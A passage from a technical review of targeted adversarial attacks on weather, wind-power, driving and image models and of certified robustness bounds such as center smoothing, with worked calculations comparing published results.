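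Arif and colleagues do not report the starting or final distance, and they set no tolerance. Their evidence for success is a pair of world maps in which the attacked forecast is closer to the false temperatures than to the real ones. The maps looked much the same when they altered only the temperature near the ground, one of 20 variables.

They then restricted the attack to a patch over South America and added penalties for extreme values and abrupt changes. The forecast stayed nearly the same outside the patch, as intended, but the temperatures inside it changed without matching the target. The researchers suspect that the model dilutes local changes by mixing information between neighbouring regions. This attack could easily pass for a success if the errors inside and outside the patch weren't measured separately.

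Their comparison with random noise also makes the perturbations look smaller than they are. In total size, the temperature-only perturbation was 0.565 times as large as the Gaussian noise, and the patch was 0.105 times as large. But the noise covered all 20 variables. Per altered value, the temperature perturbation is about 2.5 times as strong as the noise, and the patch is about twice as strong, assuming that it too changed only temperature.

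### Extreme weather as a threshold

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, Google's diffusion-based forecasting model. Each 12-hour forecast takes many denoising steps, so computing a gradient through all of them is impractical. At each iteration, the attack instead runs a shortened version with two noise levels, one high and one low. It repeats this 50 times with fresh noise so that the perturbation doesn't depend on a single random draw. The researchers judged the result by the median of five full forecasts.

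They allowed the perturbation to raise the total noise in the weather data by at most 0.25 per cent. Because the variances of independent noise sources add, the perturbation's standard deviation could be about 7 per cent of the existing noise's (√(1 + 0.07²) is roughly 1.0025). They believe someone who controlled one weather satellite could introduce a larger perturbation than this.

An attack succeeded if it pushed the forecast for two days after the altered observations past a threshold for extreme weather. The threshold was the 99th percentile of each year's largest departure from the normal weather for the date, averaged over all grid points. Attacks on 100 cities and towns reached it with an average noise increase of about 0.08 per cent for wind and temperature and less than 0.05 per cent for rain. With the full 0.25 per cent increase, the forecast wind rose by 30.7 metres per second,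 the temperature by 24.6 degrees and the rain by 221 millimetres in 12 hours.

These figures measure how far the forecast moved, not its distance from a target, because the attacker never named a value to aim for. The lack of a target also made the forecast implausible. When Imgrund and colleagues hid the European heatwave of 2006 by minimising the temperature in one region, the forecast fell to between 5 and 10 degrees around the North Sea, far too cold for summer. The heat also disappeared from neighbouring regions they hadn't aimed at. The researchers suggest that an attacker could avoid this by specifying the desired temperature, which would make it an attack on a target output.

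The attack on the Hurricane Katrina forecast came closer to a specific target. It lowered the forecast wind where the storm came ashore near New Orleans and raised it at another place on the coast. The forecast track moved to that second place, and the air pressure changed along with the wind even though the attack loss did not include pressure. The evidence is a map of the two tracks, with no distance given in kilometres.

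### Spill-over and missing rain

Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, measured what this attack does outside its target region. They study how small changes to the atmosphere might reduce dangerous rain, so the changes must be physically possible. Their own method steers GenCast towards less rain in the region by adjusting each intermediate estimate as the model removes noise. They take the difference between the steered and unsteered forecasts as the perturbation and feed it into the next forecast.

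They tested both methods on all 219 extreme rain events that met their threshold in 2022, changing only temperature and wind. The success rate is the share of grid points that began above the threshold and ended below it.

| | Imgrund attack | Guided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Rain removed in the region | 95% | 80% |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Off-target root mean square change (× 10⁻⁴) | 15.95 | 3.10 |
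| Off-target mean absolute change (× 10⁻⁶) | 435 | 8.4 |

The two attacks have the same success rate, but the Imgrund attack disturbed the rest of the world about 5 times as much by root mean square and 50 times as much by mean. The ratio of root mean square to mean shows how widely the changes are spread. If a share p of the map changes by the same amount and the rest doesn't change, the ratio is 1/√p. It is about 3.7 for the Imgrund attack and 37 for guided sampling, as if the Imgrund attack had altered 7 per cent of the map and guided sampling 0.07 per cent.

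Ueyama and colleagues found that guided sampling moved some of the rain into neighbouring areas, as expected if moisture has to go somewhere. In some cases the Imgrund attack made the rain vanish with no visible effect nearby, which they consider unrealistic. Off-target error therefore penalises the more plausible result. Removing a storm while keeping every surrounding value the same may be physically impossible, so an attacker who wants a convincing forecast should let the surroundings change as they would in nature. A fairer test for weather might measure off-target error only beyond a border around the target region.

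### A storm track as the target

Many decisions depend on features that software extracts from weather maps, such as the path of a tropical cyclone. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the attacker specify that path. The forecasting model GraphCast produces the maps, and a program called TempestExtremes finds the cyclones in them using fixed rules. The target is a series of maps with a 1 wherever the attacker wants the cyclone to be and a 0 everywhere else.

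A whole-map average is nearly useless for a cyclone target because cyclones occupy less than 0.01 per cent of the locations at any time. A forecast with no cyclone therefore matches the target at more than 99.99 per cent of them. The researchers instead count how many target positions the detected track hits and how many false positions it adds. These counts correspond to the in-target and off-target errors.

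The rules in TempestExtremes have no useful gradient, so the attack, Cyc-Attack, trains a neural network to imitate them. During training, locations near the cyclone get partial credit:

credit = exp(−D² / (2σ²))

where D is the distance from the true position, and the credit drops to zero beyond a fixed radius. With a σ of 2 grid cells, a position one cell away gets 0.88 and one three cells away gets 0.32. The imitation then learns that a near miss is better than a distant one, which exact matching of 0s and 1s would not teach it. Further terms in the attack keep the weather close to the original forecast and discourage zigzag tracks that a meteorologist would notice.

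Deng, Santos and colleagues report more hits and fewer false alarms than with standard attacks. Most of their method alters the weather maps after GraphCast has produced them, which is easier than altering the input observations. They also use the altered maps as intermediate targets for a second attack that starts from the observations.

### Forecasts within bounds

An attacker may not need exact values at all. Heinrich and colleagues call an attack semi-targeted if the output only has to meet certain constraints, such as the hourly bounds behind their bounded error. The attacker maximises the forecast's error within those bounds:

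maximise d(f(x + δ), y) subject to a ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ b

where y is the true value. The bounds keep the false forecast believable, which an untargeted attack can't ensure. In practice, the researchers subtract 1,000 times the violation of the bounds from the error and let the optimiser maximise the result.

The attacks were tested on two models that predict wind power for the next eight hours, and changed wind speeds by at most about 0.5 metres per second. One model makes predictions for single wind farms, and the attacker can alter only the eight wind speeds forecast for the farm. The other covers the whole of Germany and takes weather maps as input, using 42,500 wind speeds for each hour's prediction. The four targets were predictions of rising, falling, constant and zigzag power.

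The wind farm model scored between 0.87 and 0.91 on the Deformation Robustness Score, where 1 means the forecast came no closer to the target. Inverting the formula suggests the attacks removed only about a tenth of the distance to the target. The model for Germany scored between 0.00 and 0.04, which corresponds to removing at least three quarters of the distance. These conversions are rough because the published scores are averages. The attacks on the model for Germany worked even for the zigzag, which no real wind would produce.

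Heinrich and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of inputs, which makes sense because the attacker has only eight wind speeds to change. But the models also differ in design and data, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Forcing the wind farm model close to a target took changes about 20 times as large, and the altered wind speeds then often had the same shape as the false power forecast. A model should predict rising power from rising wind, so such an attack falsifies the weather data without revealing a fault in the model.

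The scores for semi-targeted attacks are misleading when the clean forecast already lies within the attacker's bounds. Its distance to the bounds is then zero, and the formula gives a score of 1, which indicates a failed attack, even though the attacker has the forecast they want. The model for Germany scored 0.04 when the attacker wanted power between 50 and 75 per cent of capacity, but 0.59 for power below 25 per cent. Wind power is often below a quarter of capacity, so this flaw, rather than resistance to attack, probably explains much of the 0.59. Excluding forecasts that meet the bounds from the start would fix the problem.

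Training the model for Germany on attacked examples raised its scores for the four targets to between 0.85 and 0.90. The training used only untargeted attacks, so the protection carried over to targets absent from training. It also raised the model's ordinary error from 5.24 to 6.22 per cent of capacity.

### Two numbers instead of a map

Driving models that output a steering angle and an acceleration are a useful contrast, because an average over only two numbers can obscure little. Zhang and colleagues attack both outputs at once and report each in its own units. Their attack caused average steering errors of up to 29.2° and average speed errors of 11 to 22 kilometres per hour.

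UniAda's attack is difficult because a single perturbation has to work on every frame of a driving video, for both steering and speed. With fixed weights on the two outputs, the optimiser may make quick progress on steering but little on speed, so UniAda adjusts the weights during the search to keep both improving at similar rates. An attack on a map could use the same idea to balance in-target against off-target error, instead of using a whole-map loss that weights every location equally.

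Even here, a target can be partial. An attacker might want the car to turn without changing speed, so that the passengers notice nothing until it leaves the lane. The target would then include only steering, and UniAda's large speed errors would count against the attack.

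## Guarantees on how far an output can move

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a better search might succeed. A certificate is stronger evidence. It guarantees that every perturbation within the budget ε leaves the output within a distance R of the clean output:

d(f(x), f(x + δ)) ≤ R whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The defender can compute R without knowing what the attacker wants and then check any target against it.

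### Ruling out a target

Let D be the distance from the clean output to the target, d(f(x), t). By the triangle inequality,

D ≤ d(f(x), f(x + δ)) + d(f(x + δ), t) ≤ R + d(f(x + δ), t)

so every attack within the budget leaves a distance of at least D − R. If D is greater than R + τ, no such attack can come within τ of the target.

Suppose the output is a mask that marks an object, and d is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus intersection over union. If the target mask shares no pixels with the clean one, D is 1. With R = 0.4, the output stays at least 0.6 from the target, so their intersection over union can't exceed 0.4. We can't tighten this limit without further information. For example, if the clean mask has 150 pixels and the target has 100 others, an output that marks all 250 has an intersection over union of 0.6 with the clean mask and exactly 0.4 with the target.

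The argument fails for squared error, which doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the output is a single number, with a clean value of 0 and a target of 2, so the squared distance D is 4. A certificate of R = 1 in squared error allows the output to move to 1, which leaves a squared distance of 1. But D − R is 3, so a defender using the formula would wrongly conclude that a tolerance of 2 is safe. Taking square roots first gives the correct minimum distance, 2 − 1 = 1.

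### Bounds built into the network

The simplest way to get R is from a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. If the input moves by at most ε, then R = Lε. For a layered network, the product of the layers' constants is a valid L, so a designer can fix L in advance by limiting each layer's constant.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, give such a guarantee for models that label street scenes. For each pixel, they divide the gap between the two highest scores by √2·L, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant. No perturbation with an L2 norm below the result can change that pixel's label. The factor is √2 because the smallest change in the scores that closes the gap lowers the top score and raises the second by half the gap each.

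To change several pixels at once, the attacker has to pay for each of them out of the same budget:

sum of the squared costs of the changed pixels ≤ ε²

Sorting the pixels by how much of the budget each requires, from least to most, and adding them until the budget runs out gives the largest number that could change. If every pixel requires 0.01, at most 10,000 pixels could change under a budget of 1.

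That is only 0.5 per cent of a map of 1024 by 2048 pixels, but it would be enough to relabel about half of the 19,500-pixel pedestrian in the earlier example. Massena and colleagues can restrict the count to chosen pixels, and for the pedestrian's pixels the bound guarantees that at least 9,500 keep their label. They measure accuracy against the correct labels, but the same count works with the clean output as the reference.

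These certificates take less than 0.1 seconds to compute for a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, about 600 times faster than methods that run the model on many noisy copies. But they are pessimistic, because the calculation assumes that the attacker can produce any change in the scores up to size Lε, although many such changes may not correspond to any allowed input.

### Center smoothing

Most existing networks don't have a useful Lipschitz constant. Randomized smoothing avoids the need for one by running the model on noisy copies of the input and combining the results. For a classifier, the combined output is the most common label. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, extend the idea to outputs such as pictures and boxes, which have no most common value:

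1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, and run the model on each copy.
2. Find a small ball, measured by d, that contains at least half of the outputs.
3. Check on fresh noisy copies that the ball still covers about half of the outputs. If it doesn't, give no answer.
4. Return the centre of the ball as the new output.

Finding the smallest such ball can be very hard for a general distance. Kumar and Goldstein therefore choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. The resulting ball has at most twice the radius of the smallest one, because any two points in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart.

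The guarantee uses a result that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 for classifiers. If a share p of the noisy copies of x give outputs in some set, then after any perturbation of L2 size at most ε, the share is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ε equal to σ, a ball that covers 87 per cent of the outputs before the attack still covers 55 per cent afterwards.

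Let ρ be the radius around the clean centre that contains this 87 per cent, plus a small allowance for sampling error. After the attack, more than 55 per cent of the noisy outputs still lie within ρ of the old centre, and the ball around the new centre covers at least 45 per cent of the noisy outputs. These shares total more than 100 per cent, so at least one output lies in both balls. The new ball's radius is at most 2ρ because of the approximation in the second step. By the triangle inequality, the two centres are therefore at most 3ρ apart, so R = 3ρ. In the experiments, the probability of this guarantee failing because of sampling was at most 1 per cent.

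The distance d has to be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, but it may be zero for two different outputs. If it isn't symmetric, the defender can use the sum or the larger of the two directions. The triangle inequality can also hold in a weaker form,

d(a, c) ≤ γ(d(a, b) + d(b, c))

with γ = 2 for squared distances such as LPIPS. The bound then grows from 3ρ to 10ρ. The exclusion argument weakens too, since the distance left is now at least D/γ − R instead of D − R.

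### What center smoothing certified

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on 50 random examples per task. For a face detector, with budgets of up to 0.5 in L2 norm and ε set at twice σ, the median certified Jaccard distance stayed below 0.2. This means that, for a typical picture, the detector's box under any attack within the budget overlaps the clean box by at least 80 per cent and a target elsewhere in the picture by at most 20 per cent. Because the figure is a median, up to half the pictures may have weaker guarantees.

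A bound this tight requires very stable boxes. When ε is twice σ and there are 10,000 samples, ρ is nearly the largest distance in the sample. For 3ρ to stay below 0.2, almost every noisy box must therefore overlap the central one by more than 93 per cent.

They also certified BigGAN, an image generator, against changes of up to 0.05 to its latent code. Here the certified LPIPS distance grew faster with the budget, as expected from the factor of 10. For autoencoders on digits and small photographs, they used total variation distance, which adds up how much the error changes from each pixel to its neighbours.

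The smoothed outputs were much closer to the original models' outputs than the certified distance, so the loss of quality was small. The main drawback is computing time. The face detector had to run 20,000 times per picture: 5,000 times to find the centre, 5,000 to check it and 10,000 to compute the bound. Smoothing and certifying one example took between one and three minutes on a single graphics card. The autoencoders also had to train on noisy pictures. Without it, both the smoothing error and the certified distance got worse, though the certificates were still of some use.

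### Tighter bounds for single numbers

For models that output a single number, such as an angle or an age, a defender can simply average the outputs over the noise. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, bound how far this average can move, using the variance C of the noisy outputs:

R = √C · √(e^(ε²/σ²) − 1)

They then improve the bound by also measuring G, the length of the average's gradient:

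R = √(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²) + εG

For a linear model, the noise produces a variance of exactly σ²G², so the first term is zero and R is εG, the true worst case. Knowing the gradient also helps when it is small. If C and σ are both 1 and the output may move by at most 1, the certified budget is 0.83 using the variance alone and 0.99 if G is also known to be 0.2.

Zhang and Frank also use known limits on the output, such as the range of human ages. They compare their method with α-smoothing, an earlier method that relies on the share of noisy outputs falling within an acceptable range. Each test used 100 pictures:

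| Task | Allowed movement | Average certified budget, new method | Average certified budget, α-smoothing | Pictures α-smoothing couldn't certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of a digit | 10° | 0.210 | 0.120 | 6 |
| Age from a face | 6 years | 2.152 | 0.817 | 59 |

A budget of 2.152, spread evenly over a face picture of 64 by 64 pixels, is about 5 levels per colour value on a scale from 0 to 255. But the certificates for ages used noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which must hide much of the face. The certified budget means little unless the smoothed model's accuracy is also known, because a model that guessed the same age for everyone would have a perfect certificate. On the digits, the smoothed model stayed accurate under equally strong noise, with 95 of the 100 predictions within 10° of the truth.

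To see how loose the bounds were, Zhang and Frank attacked the digit model. When the attack succeeded, it needed on average 3.4 times the certified budget. It failed for 18 digits even at a budget of 5, but for two digits it succeeded within the certified budget, in one case at 39 per cent of it. These certificates hold only with a stated probability and rely on an approximation that becomes exact with infinitely many samples, so a few of them can be expected to fail.

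### Noise that follows the data

More noise allows a larger budget, but it can also ruin the output. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a model that labels the parts of a face, in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*. With ordinary noise, certified pixel accuracy fell from 92.8 per cent at σ = 0.05 to 26.9 per cent at σ = 0.5. When they replaced the noise with variations found among the 500 most similar pictures in the data, accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 84.3 per cent.

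The comparison is not exact, because σ multiplies the spread of the similar pictures in the second case, so equal values of σ don't mean equally strong noise. More importantly for target outputs, the new certificate covers only perturbations that combine at most 500 directions. A colour picture has one direction for every colour value, and an attacker can use them all. The restriction makes sense for robustness to natural variation, which Niazi and colleagues say is their aim. For general output distances, they still cite center smoothing.

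### Autoencoders with random outputs

A variational autoencoder gives a different output on every run, so a defender can only limit how often the output moves too far. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) call a model r-robust to a perturbation if the output is more likely than not to stay within r of the clean reconstruction. They produce the clean reconstruction by decoding the mean latent code without noise.

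This gives a probabilistic version of the exclusion argument. If the target is further than r + τ from the clean reconstruction, the attack comes within τ of the target less than half the time. This may be a weak guarantee, because an attacker who can try ten times, with a 49 per cent chance each time, has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Camuto and colleagues also estimate the budget within which a model stays r-robust. To a first approximation, it is at least

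σ_min · Φ⁻¹(P) / ‖J‖

where σ_min is the smallest standard deviation in the latent code, P is the probability that the unattacked output stays within r, and ‖J‖ measures how strongly the mean code responds to the input. If σ_min is 0.1, P is 0.9 and ‖J‖ is 0.5, the budget is about 0.26. More latent noise raises σ_min but eventually lowers P, and once P falls to a half, the guarantee disappears. Because the formula treats the encoder as linear near the input, it is strictly a certificate only where that is true.

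Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, remove the approximation by training encoders and decoders with fixed Lipschitz constants. They also replace "more likely than not" with any chosen probability p. If the decoder's constant is a, the encoder's is b and the latent noise has a fixed standard deviation vector σ, the certified budget for every input is at least

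(1/b) · √((1 − p)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²)

A second formula sometimes gives a larger budget.

The experiments on handwritten digits used r = 8 and p = 0.5. With ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the formula gives a certified budget of 0.22 when both constants are 5, and only 0.05 when both are 10. Constants below about 5 damaged the reconstructions too much, and those above 10 gave no more robustness than an ordinary model, so there is little room to improve on these figures. The actual margins, estimated with attacks, were larger than the certified ones in every case.

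Even the better certified budget is far smaller than the perturbations attackers use. The latent attacks of Kos and colleagues on digits used perturbations with an L2 norm of about 2.9, which is 13 times that budget. The guarantee also allows the output to move a long way, since a distance of 8 is enough to turn 64 pixels from black to white.

### Why nobody computes the exact limit

Calculating the reachable set exactly would remove the gap between certificates and attacks, but this is hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that deciding whether such a network's output can exceed a given threshold is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

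Their proof turns a problem about graphs into a network. Take a set of points joined by edges with positive or negative weights, and ask whether some way of dividing the points into two groups gives the edges between the groups a positive total weight. Give the network one input per point, and let it compute

f(x) = Σ w_ij |x_i − x_j|

with one term per edge. Two ReLU units can compute each absolute value. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, only the edges between the groups contribute, and the output is their total weight.

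With three points and weights w₁₂ = 2, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = −3, separating the first point from the other two gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the output can be positive. The other two divisions give −1 and −4. Three points are easy to check, but 50 points have about 560 trillion divisions. Froese and colleagues show that the output is positive for some input only if it is positive for one of these divisions, so a method that could always determine whether the network's output can be positive would also solve the graph problem.

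A small perturbation budget doesn't make the problem easier. Halving an input halves the output, so if any input gives a positive output, some input arbitrarily close to zero does too. Shifting the network makes the problem equally hard around any other original input. The result therefore holds for every set of inputs that contains a ball, however small.

The threshold question is closely related to whether an output can reach a target, because the output changes continuously with the input. An output that starts below t − τ and can rise above it must therefore come within τ of t. Deciding whether a network of this kind is surjective is also NP-complete, so the surjectivity theorems for particular architectures save a lot of work.

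These results concern the worst case, and exact methods work on small networks. But Massena and colleagues note that even the leading verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. For larger models, the best attainable distance lies somewhere between D − R and the distance the best attack has reached.

### Loose bounds and nearby targets

If R is large, the guarantee may not rule out any realistic target. Kumar and Goldstein compare their method, center smoothing, with an older bound for averaged outputs. For digits of 28 by 28 pixels, the older bound gives R = 19.04 in ℓ2 distance when ε is twice σ. Two digits that each have 100 white pixels and share none of them are only √200 ≈ 14.1 apart, so this bound does not rule out one turning into the other. Center smoothing gave smaller values of R at every budget they tested.

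Even a guarantee of R = 0 can be worthless, depending on the distance used. Total variation distance ignores any change that is the same for every pixel, so the distance between an entirely black picture and an entirely white one is zero. A defender who certifies an autoencoder with this measure needs a separate bound on brightness.

Certificates are most useful against targets far from the clean output. Suppose a compressor for colour pictures of 256 by 256 pixels is certified so that no attack within the budget can move its output by more than 10 in ℓ2 distance. If the kitten and the payment request differ by 0.3 in each colour value, they are 133 apart, and the attack can get no closer than 123. An attacker could instead start from a genuine payment request and try to change one digit of the account number. In the earlier example, that target was only 9.5 away, so the certificate doesn't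 rule out even a perfect match.
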